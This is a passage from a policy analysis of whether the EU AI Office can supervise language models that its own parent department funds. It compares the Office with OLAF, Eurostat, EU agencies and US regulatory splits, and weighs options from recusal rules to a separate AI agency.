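More recent audits do not settle that either. The Austrian Court of Audit found in *Swiftly putting a single European rail system on track* (2026) that approvals for some converted systems were still pending. These delays came after the stage at which the agency checks trackside plans. They may be due to national authorities, or to the agency in its separate role of authorising trains for use in several countries. The European Court of Auditors (2026), in a report on large transport projects, found that a 2024 regulation had given the Commission more legal means to oversee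 the EU's transport network, and that the Commission had carried out most of the earlier recommendations it had accepted. These findings concern the Commission's control of projects as their funder, which does not replace an independent technical check.

The agency can send a deficient plan back to the railway, but there is no widely known case of it refusing a Union-funded line outright. The press would rarely report on a plan that the railway corrected after the agency returned it.

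ERTMS, the European rail traffic management system, and OpenEuroLLM are financially similar. In both cases the Union pays part of the cost, somebody else owns the result, and the Union has promised the public a European system. The technical comparison is weaker. ERTMS exists to make equipment compatible, and engineers have agreed specifications that run to thousands of pages. If a railway departs from them, running a train can reveal the problem. Two language models, however, can differ in almost every respect and both comply with the AI Act.

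The agency also examines a plan before the railway signs a contract, when the plan is still cheap to change, but the AI Act provides for no such check of a model's training plan.

### Medicines: assessing methods from research partnerships

The EU often funds research that helps companies test drugs, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) judges whether the resulting methods are good enough to support an application. The Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the EU and the pharmaceutical industry, funded many such projects from 2008 and was succeeded by the Innovative Health Initiative. In these partnerships, the EU mostly pays universities, hospitals and small companies, while large companies contribute staff and resources. A joint undertaking, legally separate from the EMA, awards the grants.

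PROactive, one of these projects, studied chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that makes physical activity difficult. Drug trials often measured how well patients could breathe out or how far they could walk in a test, but these results provide little information about daily life. PROactive developed two tools that combine a short questionnaire with data from a wearable activity monitor to measure how active patients are and how difficult they find physical activity.

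The project's researchers asked the EMA to assess the tools through a procedure called qualification. In 2018 the agency's committee for human medicines issued a favourable opinion on their use in COPD trials. A company can rely on that opinion when it designs a trial, though it must still prove that its drug works. If the evidence for a method is insufficient, the EMA can instead give confidential advice on what further studies are needed, so researchers may in effect be refused without the public learning of it.

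The EMA's management board includes representatives of the member states, the Commission, Parliament, patients and doctors. The board appoints the executive director, whom the Commission proposes. Member states nominate most of the experts on the medicines committee, and most of the agency's income comes from company fees. The EMA therefore depends little on the research budget that paid for PROactive, and much more on the industry whose products it assesses.

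The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) rules on competing interests reflect that dependence. EU law forbids committee members and experts to have interests in the pharmaceutical industry that could affect their impartiality, and requires them to declare their interests every year. The agency's policy distinguishes direct interests, such as a job with a drug company or shares in it, from indirect ones, such as running a company's clinical trial. Depending on the interest, an expert may have to stay out of a discussion, a vote or the whole procedure. Having a separate agency does not guarantee that these rules work, as the *August Wolff* judgment concerned one of the EMA's own procedures.

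The rules mainly address ties to companies. They are less suited to an expert who has spent five years on a publicly funded project and believes in its method. Such an expert may also have company ties to declare, because drug companies take part in these partnerships.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has sometimes been a participant as well as an assessor. From 2009 it coordinated PROTECT, an Innovative Medicines Initiative project on monitoring the safety of drugs, with the company GlaxoSmithKline as deputy coordinator. The EMA had good reason to take part, since a regulator knows which safety questions current methods fail to answer. But leading the project gave the agency a stake in it, despite its separate legal personality, and if the EMA later had to judge a method from PROTECT, it would be judging work it had led.

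Unlike Prelude's researchers, PROactive's had a strong reason to seek an opinion from the regulator, the EMA. Without that opinion, a drug company might hesitate to spend money on a trial that used their tools. OpenEuroLLM would gain nothing comparable from asking the AI Office for an opinion. The EMA also assesses a method for a stated use and group of patients. A general-purpose model has no such limits, so good performance in one setting is weak evidence that it will work well in another.

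### What the four arrangements share

Most of the approvals are required before use, so a project can't proceed until the regulator acts. The Security Accreditation Board can favour Galileo only by adopting a decision, which its chair must sign, whereas the AI Office can favour Prelude by doing nothing. This difference may matter as much as how the bodies are organised. Medicines fit the pattern only in part, because researchers can publish a method without the EMA's opinion, but a drug needs authorisation before it goes on sale.

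None of the agencies in these four fields is fully independent of the Commission, which proposes candidates for their top posts, sits on their boards and drafts the EU budget they draw money from. But the people who approve a project generally do not manage the money that pays for it, and member states share control of the approving body. By contrast, the AI Office's director oversees both funding and enforcement.

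There is little evidence that these arrangements produce tougher decisions. National authorities caused the clearest delay, to EGNOS, before EASA took over, and no agency is publicly known to have rejected a flagship Union project outright. The four cases show that the EU can separate approval from funding and still complete its projects, but not how often the separation has changed a result.

| Question | Space: Galileo and EGNOS | Aviation: EGNOS services | Rail: ERTMS | Medicines: research methods |
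|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the project? | The Union, which owns the systems | The Union, through EUSPA's contract with ESSP | Railways and states, with Union grants | The Union and industry |
| Who approves it? | Security Accreditation Board | EASA | EU Agency for Railways checks plans; national authorities allow use | EMA |
| Who appoints the approver? | Member states nominate the voting members, who elect the chair | Management board, from Commission candidates | Management board, from Commission candidates | Management board appoints the director; member states nominate most committee members |
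| Who funds the approver? | EU budget, through EUSPA | EU budget and fees | EU budget and fees | Mostly fees |
| What separates it from the project? | Separate staff and chain of command; no Commission vote | Separate agency | Separate agency from the one that manages grants | Separate agency; rules on experts' interests |
| Any known refusal or delay? | No public refusal | Initial certification delayed full aviation use, before EASA took over | Agency can return plans; no widely known refusal | Unfavourable advice can stay confidential |
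| Where does the comparison with language models fail most? | Union ownership; no rivals to supervise | Approval before use; measurable safety standards | Agreed technical specifications | Researchers seek approval for a defined use |

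## How independent can a service inside the Commission be?

A service can belong to the Commission and still be free to refuse its orders. The EU's anti-fraud office has that freedom in its investigations, and the EU's statistical office makes the final decisions on its own figures. In competition cases, an official outside the investigating department rules on disputes over companies' procedural rights. All three are part of the Commission rather than decentralised agencies, so the AI Office could have similar protection without leaving the Commission.

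### OLAF and the ban on instructions

OLAF, the European Anti-Fraud Office, investigates fraud and corruption involving EU money, which includes grants such as OpenEuroLLM's. It also investigates serious misconduct by the staff and members of EU institutions, including commissioners. The Commission set it up in April 1999, six weeks after all the commissioners resigned over mismanagement and favouritism.

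The European Union's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) No 883/2013* (2013), which the Commission cannot change alone, now protects OLAF's independence. OLAF's director-general may neither seek nor take instructions from any government or EU institution about opening, carrying out or reporting on an investigation. Unlike ordinary officials, the director-general must therefore refuse such instructions even from the Commission, and can take the Commission to court if one of its measures threatens that independence.

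The Commission appoints the director-general, but only from three candidates that Parliament and the Council have agreed on. The term lasts seven years and cannot be renewed, so the director-general cannot earn a second term by pleasing the commissioners.

A Supervisory Committee monitors OLAF's investigative work. Parliament, the Council and the Commission jointly choose its five outside members. They may not interfere in a current investigation, but they can see the files of closed and dismissed cases. The director-general must also tell them regularly about cases in which OLAF opened no investigation. This is relevant to the suspicion that a sponsor goes easy on its own projects, because people outside the hierarchy learn which cases OLAF did not investigate.

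A weaker rule applies when institutions and member states ask OLAF to investigate. OLAF must decide within two months and give reasons if it refuses, but failing to decide in that time legally counts as a decision not to investigate.

OLAF has less control over its money. It has its own line in the EU budget, with the details in an annex, so a cut would be visible. But the line sits in the Commission's section of the budget, and the Commission proposes the amount. The OLAF Supervisory Committee comments on the draft each year, most recently for 2027, as its *Documents* page shows.

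### The Kessler case

In 2012 an investigation by OLAF, the anti-fraud office inside the Commission, helped end the career of John Dalli, the commissioner for health. OLAF found that an associate of his had asked a Swedish tobacco company for €60 million to get an EU ban on its product lifted. Dalli denied knowing about the request but left office, either voluntarily or under pressure.

Belgian prosecutors then suspected Giovanni Kessler, OLAF's director-general, of illegally listening in on a witness's telephone call during the investigation. They needed the Commission to lift his immunity. According to Courthouse News' *Top EU Court Punts Immunity Case of Former Anti-Fraud Chief*, the Commission refused twice and took a year to decide on the third request. The commissioners agreed on 2 March 2016 (Agence Europe, 2016).

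OLAF saw the lifting of its chief's immunity as a threat to its independence. Its press office said that suing the Commission would be "an unprecedented step" but a crucial one (Nielsen, 2016, *Olaf considers court action against EU commission*). The chair of Parliament's budgetary control committee disagreed, arguing that prosecutors could at last investigate a serious violation of Belgian law (Gräßle, 2016, *Lifting of OLAF chief's immunity long overdue says Parliament's budgetary control chief*).

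Kessler sued, but the president of the General Court (2016) declined to suspend the Commission's decision, because it had not stopped Kessler from doing his job or OLAF from working properly. The General Court later ruled in his favour, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (2020) set that judgment aside. It agreed that the Commission should have heard Kessler first, but was not convinced that a hearing would have changed the outcome, and sent the case back. In Belgium, an appeal court ended the criminal case in 2024 without a conviction or penalty.

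The protections partly worked. Kessler kept his post until he took a job in Italy in 2017, and he could challenge his own employer in court. But the law still let the Commission put pressure on him by lifting his immunity from prosecution. Within weeks, the European Court of Auditors asked for a clearer procedure, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Auditors suggests clarifying process for lifting immunity from OLAF's director-general* (2016). Since a 2020 reform, the Commission has had to consult the Supervisory Committee before lifting the immunity of OLAF's head, but it need not follow the committee's advice.

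Dalli made the reverse complaint, that the Commission had violated OLAF's independence in the investigation against him. The General Court dismissed his complaint in 2019, according to eucrim's *General Court*. He lost his appeal, as Wahl reported in *CJEU Puts an End to Dalli Action against OLAF* (2021).

OLAF opened 254 cases in 2025, concluded 209 and recommended that the EU recover €597 million. These figures measure activity but can't show whether OLAF spared anyone. OLAF can only recommend recovery or discipline, and other authorities decide whether to act.

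The safeguards also depend on posts being filled. According to EU Reporter, an acting director-general took over on 1 August 2025 because the previous head's term had ended before the Commission appointed a successor. An acting head who hopes for the permanent job has a reason to avoid annoying the Commission, and a fixed term is meant to remove that reason. The Supervisory Committee had only four members for much of the second half of 2024, according to its annual report on EUR-Lex.

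### Eurostat and the right to publish awkward figures

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, is a Commission department with a narrower kind of independence. Regulation 223/2009, the EU's basic law on statistics, protects the choice of methods and sources, and the timing and content of publications, from political pressure. Since 2015, Eurostat's director-general has had sole responsibility within the Commission for these decisions and may not take instructions on them.

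The Greek debt crisis prompted much of this. In October 2009 a new Greek government announced that the year's deficit would be about 12.5 per cent of GDP; its predecessor had forecast 3.7 per cent that spring. In a January 2010 report, the Commission blamed deliberate misreporting and political interference in Greece's statistics. Eurostat had repeatedly questioned Greek figures but could not examine the underlying accounts properly. The EU therefore gave it stronger powers to inspect government accounts in 2010, and in 2015 strengthened the independence of both Eurostat and the national statistical offices.

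The Commission still appoints Eurostat's director-general and proposes its budget. Outside oversight comes from a board of seven experts, the European Statistical Governance Advisory Board, which reports every year on Eurostat's compliance with the code of practice for European statistics. Parliament and the Council choose the members. The director-general also appears before a parliamentary committee each year.

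Eurostat produces its figures independently, but the Commission decides what to do about them. In 2016 Jean-Claude Juncker, then the Commission's president, said that France had received leeway under the EU's deficit rules "because it is France". This was political leniency, but the public could see it because Eurostat had published the deficit. If the AI Office's technical staff had the same right to publish, they could report how many operations were used to train a EUROPA model. The commissioners could still decline to act, but they would have to do so publicly.

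### The hearing officer in competition cases

When the Commission investigates a cartel, the same department gathers the evidence and drafts the decision. Companies have long complained that the Commission acts as both prosecutor and judge. It created the post of hearing officer in 1982 to protect companies' procedural rights, and in 2001 it moved the post out of the competition department. Hearing officers are now attached to the competition commissioner, so they do not report to the director-general who runs the investigations.

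The hearing officers' current terms come from a decision that the Commission's president adopted in 2011. It requires them to act independently. If the Commission removes or transfers a hearing officer, it must publish its reasons, which makes it harder to punish one quietly. But hearing officers have no protected budget or supervisory board, and the Commission could change their terms by itself.

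Hearing officers can decide whether a company may see a disputed document, whether the Commission may disclose business secrets, and whether to extend the deadline for replying to the charges. They also run the oral hearing. Their final report covers whether the Commission has respected the parties' rights. The commissioners receive this report with the draft decision, and the Commission publishes it with the final decision.

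Hearing officers cannot block a fine or make the competition department open a case. If the department plans to reject a complaint, the complainant can ask the hearing officer for documents the department relied on, but the department still decides whether to drop the case. Hearing officers also don't catch every procedural fault. In 2022 the General Court annulled a €997 million fine on the chipmaker Qualcomm, partly because the competition department had not kept proper records of meetings with other companies.

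For OpenEuroLLM or a commercial provider facing a fine, a hearing officer would be a useful addition to the right to see the file, but no such post is publicly known to exist for AI cases. It would do little for the small company in the earlier example that complains about Prelude's training data, because that company mainly worries that nobody will open a case.

### Trade and politics in Digital Services Act cases

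DG CNECT also enforces the Digital Services Act, and the staff who do this have no special protection from political instructions. They answer to Virkkunen and to the same director-general as the staff of the AI Office. The law has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, so it offers a longer record of what happens when enforcement conflicts with the Commission's other interests.

The clearest allegation concerns X, Elon Musk's social network. The Commission made preliminary findings against the company in July 2024. A year later, while the EU was negotiating tariffs with the United States, the *Financial Times* reported that the Commission had delayed its decision on X until the outlook for the trade talks was clearer. The Commission replied that it enforced its digital rules independently of trade negotiations.

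An episode in the competition department gives reason to question that reply. In September 2025 the Commission postponed a fine on Google's advertising business after the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, raised objections, according to news reports. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. Trade concerns seem to have affected the timing, though not necessarily the result. The hearing officer's independence did not prevent the delay, because the objections came from a commissioner.

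In November 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, openly linked lower tariffs on European steel to changes in the EU's digital rules. Eleven days later the Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, ordering X to pay €120 million for a misleading verification badge, an inadequate advertising archive and poor access to data for researchers. The timing suggests that the Commission did not put trade first, but the fine came almost 17 months after its preliminary findings.

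The size of the fine is weak evidence of how independent the service is. The maximum is 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*), but X is privately owned and does not publish full accounts, so the fine is hard to compare with the maximum. Virkkunen said the Commission did not aim to impose the highest possible fines. The more politically sensitive part of the investigation, on illegal content and disinformation, was still open when she announced the decision.

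American critics accused the Commission of the opposite, enforcing the law too eagerly for political reasons. In December 2025 the US government announced visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had promoted the law, and four campaigners. In February 2026 Republicans on the judiciary committee of the House of Representatives accused the Commission of using the law to censor political speech. The US government then decided to support Musk's court challenge to the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. The Commission has answered that the rules concern platforms' conduct, whatever their nationality.

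The list of supervised companies gives that answer some support. Peers counts nearly half of the companies whose services the Commission has designated for the strictest rules as non-American, including the European firms Zalando and Booking.com. In 2025 the Commission successfully defended Zalando's designation against the company's challenge in the General Court. But designation depends mainly on user numbers, so it leaves less room for favouritism than a decision to investigate, and Zalando is not a project that DG CNECT chose for a grant.

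The cases of 2026 suggest that the Commission kept enforcing its digital rules after the American reaction. In July it sent TikTok preliminary findings about the safety of minors' accounts, according to EUbusiness' *EU charges TikTok with breaching online safety rules for children* (2026). It also made a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive use, as Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* reports. In August it designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine.

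Other cases ended in agreement. The Commission accepted X's plan for complying with its transparency duties, according to EUbusiness's *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). It also accepted Meta's promises to make it easier for users to report illegal content (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Such agreements can bring improvements faster than going to court, but they can also help the Commission avoid a confrontation with Washington, and the public cannot easily tell which reason mattered more.

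European politicians also put pressure on the Commission. In September 2026 members of the European Parliament demanded that it force Meta to change its platforms' design, according to Digital Journal's *EU lawmakers demand Brussels force Meta to 'protect' European children* (2026). The demand was public, so Meta could answer it. A request from one commissioner to another to delay a decision by a few weeks is much harder to detect, and the Commission does not have to explain why a decision is late.

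Trade pressure would mostly make the Commission lenient towards American companies, whereas its role as a funder would favour European ones. In either case, senior people could delay an investigation and the investigators could not prevent it. Giving the service its own source of money would not solve this. The largest platforms pay the Commission an annual fee for their supervision, so Digital Services Act enforcement depends less on the ordinary budget than the AI Office does, but the same commissioners still take the decisions.

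### A supervisor outside the Commission

The European Data Protection Supervisor makes sure that EU institutions, including the Commission, obey data protection law. It is separate from the Commission, and Regulation 2018/1725 requires it to act with "complete independence". Parliament and the Council appoint its head for five years from a list that the Commission draws up, and only the Court of Justice can dismiss the head. The supervisor also has its own section of the EU budget.

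In May 2021 the supervisor began investigating the Commission's use of Microsoft 365, its email and document software. In March 2024 it found that the Commission had broken the law. The contract did not specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect and for what purposes, and the Commission had not ensured adequate protection for data sent outside Europe. The supervisor ordered the Commission to correct these faults, and to stop any transfers that lacked proper protection, by 9 December 2024.

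The Commission and Microsoft both challenged the decision in court, but the Commission also changed its contract and its technical arrangements. In July 2025 the supervisor concluded that the Commission had remedied the infringements and closed its enforcement case without imposing a fine. The Commission never had to stop using Microsoft 365, but it had to accept a public finding against itself and prove that it had corrected the infringements.

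No internal service has quite this position. OLAF can investigate a commissioner, but the Commission usually decides what to do with OLAF's recommendations about Commission staff. The data protection supervisor can give the Commission an order. People who complain to the supervisor about the handling of their data and hear nothing for three months can also challenge the silence in court as a refusal, which the small company with a complaint about Prelude has no right to do.

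A supervisor outside the Commission can also face disputes over appointments and doubts about its independence. When the European Data Protection Supervisor's term ended in December 2024, Parliament and the Council favoured different candidates, and the incumbent had to stay on. Parliament's preferred candidate was a Commission official, and critics questioned whether he could judge his former employer.

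### What the AI Office has and lacks

The table compares the formal protections. The AI Office's entries cover its supervision of general-purpose models.

| Protection | OLAF | Eurostat | Hearing officer | Data Protection Supervisor | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for independence | Regulation | Regulation | Decision of the Commission's president | Treaty and regulation | No specific clause |
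| Ban on instructions from the Commission | Yes, on investigations | Yes, on statistics | Duty to act independently | Yes | No |
| Protection of the head | Seven-year term, not renewable; can sue the Commission | Sole responsibility for methods and releases | Published reasons for removal | Only the Court can dismiss | None beyond ordinary staff rules |
| Money | Own line in the Commission's budget | Part of the Commission's budget | No separate budget | Own section of the EU budget | Shares Digital Europe funds with grants |
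| Specialised outside oversight | Supervisory Committee | Statistical Governance Advisory Board | None | Parliament, through appointment and annual reports | None of the office itself; a scientific panel advises on models |
| Check on cases nobody opened | Supervisory Committee hears of them | Does not apply | None | Complainants can go to court | Ombudsman or auditors, after the event |

The AI Office has the general guarantees of all Commission services, such as the duty of impartiality and court review of fines. Its scientific panel resembles OLAF's committee only superficially, because the panel is not responsible for checking how the office chooses its cases.

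The 2024 decision that created the AI Office does not give its head a fixed term or the right to refuse instructions about a particular provider. If Virkkunen told the head to leave EUROPA alone for six months, the head could object, as any official can when an order seems irregular. But a request to spend those months on more urgent cases would look regular, and nobody outside the Commission would have to learn of it.

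## What would separating the two roles involve?

Separation could mean anything from a published rule on who may work on a case to a new EU agency. The Commission could adopt most of the lighter measures by itself, but only Parliament and the Council could create an agency. The table lists the options from lightest to heaviest, with estimated costs and times.

| Option | Legal act | Cost | Time | Distortion it removes | What remains |
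|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recusal and disclosure rules | Internal instruction or Commission decision | Mainly staff time | Weeks or months | Officials judging projects they chose or managed | Shared superiors |
| Outside evaluation of funded models | Conditions in funding awards; contracts with evaluators | Fees and computing time for each model | Months | Officials avoiding or softening technical findings | The Commission decides whether to act on them |
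| Protected enforcement unit in DG CNECT | Commission decision, or an amendment to the AI Act for lasting protection | Extra management and support posts | Months for a decision; a year or more for an amendment | Instructions from people who also fund models | The College and its industrial policy |
| Grants moved to an executive agency or another department | Commission decision | Transfer of posts and files | About a year | The granting authority defending its own approvals | DG CNECT's funding policy; computing time |
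| Decentralised AI agency | New EU regulation | Perhaps €34 million a year for 200 staff | Five years or more | The shared chain of command | Powers reserved for the Commission; political pressure |

### Recusal, disclosure and outside evaluation

A recusal rule would bar anyone who had chosen, managed or reviewed a funded project from working on AI Act cases about its provider, perhaps for three years. It should also cover cases against close competitors, so that an official who helped choose EUROPA could not lead an investigation of a rival model. The rule would require few changes, because the officials who handle OpenEuroLLM's grant probably work outside the AI Office. It would also give the Commission a safeguard to point to in court, since separate offices and limits on the use of files helped it win the Otis case.

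The rule is hardest to apply to the most senior officials. Lucilla Sioli and Roberto Viola are responsible for both funding and supervision, so they would have to stand aside from every case about a funded model. Those cases would then go to Virkkunen, who has publicly praised EUROPA. The Commission could name a senior official from another department to decide them, but that would be a step towards a protected unit.

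Disclosure would help with the cases that nobody opens. The AI Office could publish a short explanation whenever it closed a file on a funded model, and yearly figures on how often it questioned funded and unfunded providers. There are so few funded providers that the figures might identify them, but providers could agree to that when they accept public money.

An outside evaluation would put on record a technical opinion that DG CNECT had not written. The Commission needs legal grounds for a formal evaluation as a supervisor, but as a funder it can require one before release as a condition of the award. One per cent of OpenEuroLLM's EU grant would have provided about €206,000 for this. EUROPA is a better candidate for such a condition than OpenEuroLLM because it has not yet released a model and might cross the systemic-risk threshold.

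The choice of experts would matter a lot. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, criticise the Act for giving too little detail on how the AI Office should select them. They suggest learning from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which sets criteria for medical evidence and commissions independent reviews. If the Commission also promised to publish each evaluation, the public could see when it ignored a bad result.

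### A protected enforcement unit

The Commission could place the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit under a director with no funding duties. OLAF and Eurostat, both Commission services, have a legal right to refuse instructions, and the new director could have the same right in individual cases. The director could also have a fixed term, a separate budget line and, like the chair of the Security Accreditation Board, control over staff promotions.

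Article 88 leaves the Commission free to organise its services, so it could set up a separate unit by its own decision. It could reverse that decision just as easily, perhaps when the unit had become inconvenient. Only an amendment to the AI Act would prevent this. The AI Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to publication, but the legislators were hurrying to postpone rules that were about to apply, and a separation clause would have no such deadline.

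The College would still adopt the most important decisions, but a protected director could insist on sending it a draft fine against a funded provider. To block the fine, the commissioners would have to reject the draft or leave it unanswered. They could no longer stop the case by privately asking the director to drop it.

Protection from instructions does not oblige anyone to open a case, however. During the Omnibus negotiations, the Council briefly considered such an obligation for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. According to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, an early draft required the office to start proceedings when it had a reasonable suspicion, but the next draft only allowed it to do so.

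A duty of this kind for funded models would help the small company complaining about Prelude more than a reorganisation would, because the company could ask a court to enforce it. But the office would have to spend time on trivial breaches. A reasonable compromise would be to apply the four-month deadline for a reasoned answer that the Omnibus already sets for requests from national authorities.

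### Moving the grants elsewhere

The Commission could keep its supervisory role and transfer the management of language model funding to an executive agency, a body it sets up to manage spending programmes on its behalf. The European Health and Digital Executive Agency already manages some Digital Europe grants, so the Commission could add language models to its tasks without creating a new agency. The EU's 2003 regulation on executive agencies requires a cost-benefit analysis first. The start of the next long-term EU budget, due in 2028, would be a convenient time for the change because OpenEuroLLM's grant ends in January of that year.

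The agency would then check the work, approve the reports and decide whether to recover money. If the AI Office found fault with a funded model's copyright policy, it would no longer embarrass colleagues in its own department who had just accepted the policy.

DG CNECT would still want the winners of its funding calls to do well, though. Executive agencies may not make political choices, so the Commission would continue to decide what to fund and why. Its officials also sit on the agencies' steering committees. DG CNECT, which wrote the call for a sovereign European model, would go on writing such calls.

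Moving all funding policy to another department, such as the one for research and innovation, would go further, because different commissioners would then answer for funding and supervision. But EUROPA, the largest project, is supported mainly with computing time from EuroHPC, so DG CNECT would keep its part in it unless the Commission also gave another department its seat on EuroHPC's governing board. DG CNECT would also lose some of the technical knowledge it gains from following projects.

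### The independent office that Parliament wanted

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act left enforcement to national authorities, with a board to coordinate them. In November 2022 Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, suggested replacing the board with an independent AI Office. According to Competition Policy International's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU’s AI Rulebook*, the office would have had its own legal personality, funding and staff. When national authorities disagreed about who should handle a case, the office would have had three months to issue a binding decision.

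In February 2023 Bertuzzi reported that the negotiators had cut back the office's role, possibly because of concerns about resources. Under their new draft, the Commission would settle disagreements over the most dangerous systems that broke the rules, leaving the office to settle those over systems that complied but were still dangerous.

Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The European Parliament's summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes the AI Office as an independent body of the Union, based in Brussels and accountable to Parliament and the Council. K&L Gates' *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) adds that member states would have controlled it through a management board that also included the Commission and three other EU bodies.

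This office would have been more independent than today's, but also much weaker. Its main tasks would have been to advise, mediate and coordinate joint investigations. Under the amendments published on EUR-Lex, national authorities would have enforced the rules for foundation models, then the term for large general models. Parliament wanted those authorities to "neither seek nor take instructions from any body". The final Act requires them to be independent and impartial but leaves out the ban on instructions.

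Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated the final text behind closed doors, so the reasons for their choice must partly be inferred. One reason was money. Conservative members of Parliament had previously objected to the cost of an agency, as Competition Policy International notes, and the EU had already fixed its budget up to 2027. The member states' position of December 2022 had also called for a stronger board, but not for an agency.

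Timing probably mattered too. ChatGPT appeared in the same month as the negotiators' first proposal for an office, and over the following year they came to want central enforcement for general-purpose models. The duties for these models were to apply only a year after the Act entered into force. A new agency would have needed a director, a board and staff before it could act, all of which the Commission already had. Negotiators reached a political agreement on the night of 8 December 2023. The Commission set up the AI Office the following month, while Parliament and the Council were still examining the text, as Agence Europe reported. The office kept the name Parliament had proposed, without the legal personality Parliament had wanted for it.

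### What an agency could lawfully decide

EU law restricts the powers that the legislature may give to an agency. The restriction goes back to *Meroni* (1958). The High Authority, the Commission's forerunner for coal and steel, had let two private bodies run a scheme that made scrap iron cheaper for steelmakers, and had let them charge companies for it. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill and won.

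The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if a court can check their use against objective criteria, but may not delegate a wide discretion that amounts to making economic policy. Delegating such discretion would transfer responsibility to a body that the treaties had not made responsible.

The Court applied this more generously in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014). A 2012 regulation let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, ban short selling in an emergency. Short sellers sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back more cheaply. The United Kingdom objected that the regulation gave ESMA too much discretion. The Court disagreed, because ESMA could act only if there was a threat to markets or financial stability across borders and national authorities had failed to deal with it. ESMA also had to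 consult other bodies and review any ban at least every three months.

An AI agency could therefore probably do most of what the AI Office does with a model like Prelude. Deciding whether a summary of training data is "sufficiently detailed" takes judgement, but it is technical judgement that a court can review. The agency could also be allowed to impose fines, since ESMA already supervises credit rating agencies directly and can fine them. The regulation on those agencies lists the infringements and sets a range of fines for each. The AI Act sets only a maximum and some general factors, so the legislature would be wise to add more detail before giving an agency the power to fine.

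Supervision of a frontier model would be harder to hand to an agency. Deciding whether the model's dangers justify taking it off the market can mean weighing a small chance of great harm against large economic benefits, which is closer to a policy decision. The treaties also allow only the Commission to adopt the delegated acts that change the systemic-risk threshold. Usually, an agency gives an opinion and the Commission decides, as with new medicines. For a EUROPA model above the threshold, that would leave the most important decision to the model's sponsor. Parliament and the Council could limit the effect of this conflict of interest by requiring the Commission to publish the agency's opinion and explain any departure from it.

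### Design and price of an AI agency

Novelli and colleagues describe three designs for enforcing AI rules at EU level. Enforcement is handled by a Commission department in the centralised design, by an agency at arm's length from the Commission in the decentralised design, and by a department and one or more agencies together in the hybrid design. They consider today's AI Office mainly centralised and expect the hybrid to work best. They also discuss turning the office into a service shared by several EU institutions, but think such services are better suited to support than to enforcement.

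The proposal for a hybrid of agency and department is about autonomy in general. It would separate the Commission's two roles only if the agency supervised models and the department kept the grants. If the agency merely tested models for DG CNECT, it would differ little from an outside evaluator, except in having a permanent staff.

Novelli and colleagues see advantages in an agency, including a clearer mission and more distance from the Commission's political plans. They also warn that it could drift away from EU policy, become isolated, or reduce its workload by claiming responsibility only for "pure AI". They doubt that the distance would be great, because research on existing agencies shows that their main contact is usually their "parent" department in the Commission, which for an AI agency would presumably be DG CNECT. One of their remedies for drift is to keep units in the Commission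 that duplicate the agency's work. These units might well improve coordination, but they would also equip the department that funds models to second-guess the agency that supervises them.

An agency can also acquire a double role. In *The case for an EU AI Agency*, DIGITAL SME welcomed Parliament's plan on behalf of smaller technology companies and hoped the agency would help them find funding and investment. A founding regulation would need to exclude such tasks expressly, because new agencies tend to attract requests for help.

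The cost would be modest by EU standards. Axel Voss has suggested 200 staff for the safety and compliance units. An agency of that size would cost about €34 million a year if each post cost about €170,000 with overheads. Some of that money already pays for people in the AI Office. Model testing and separate legal, personnel and computer services would cost extra.

The delay might be a more serious objection. The Commission proposed the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority in July 2021. Parliament and the Council adopted the law in 2024, the authority started work in Frankfurt in mid-2025, and it is due to supervise its first banks directly in 2028. At the same pace, an AI agency proposed in 2027 would start supervising providers in 2034, long after the OpenEuroLLM grant has ended. AI Office staff might also leave during the transition if they did not want to move to another city or change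 employer, and the office already finds it hard to recruit.

### Two American separations

The United States has twice split a large agency because critics thought it too close to the industry it regulated. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to encourage private companies to build nuclear reactors and also license those reactors. In 1961 it tried something like a protected unit, so that its licensing staff no longer reported to the manager who ran its development programmes. The same commissioners remained in charge of both licensing and development, and the criticism continued. In hearings on emergency cooling systems in the early 1970s, some of the government's own nuclear experts doubted that the agency's safety rules were strict enough.

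Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety the following January, while research and development went to a different agency. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by John Kemeny, found that the old agency's philosophy of promoting nuclear power still influenced the new regulator. Many of the regulator's staff had come from the old agency and kept working as they had there.

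Later critics have accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the opposite fault, demanding so much that few companies build reactors. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. A regulator that is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for new power stations has a reason to be too strict. An AI agency with no interest in whether Europe has its own models could become too strict too, which would hurt OpenEuroLLM along with everyone else.

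The other case is the Minerals Management Service, an Interior Department agency that sold drilling rights in American waters, collected the royalties and regulated safety. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in US history. A month later the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the service split into three bodies, for leasing, safety and revenue. The split was complete by October 2011.

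Salazar could act quickly because all three bodies stayed in his department, which also meant they still answered to one secretary. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the safety bureau's restructuring had not corrected long-standing weaknesses in its oversight.

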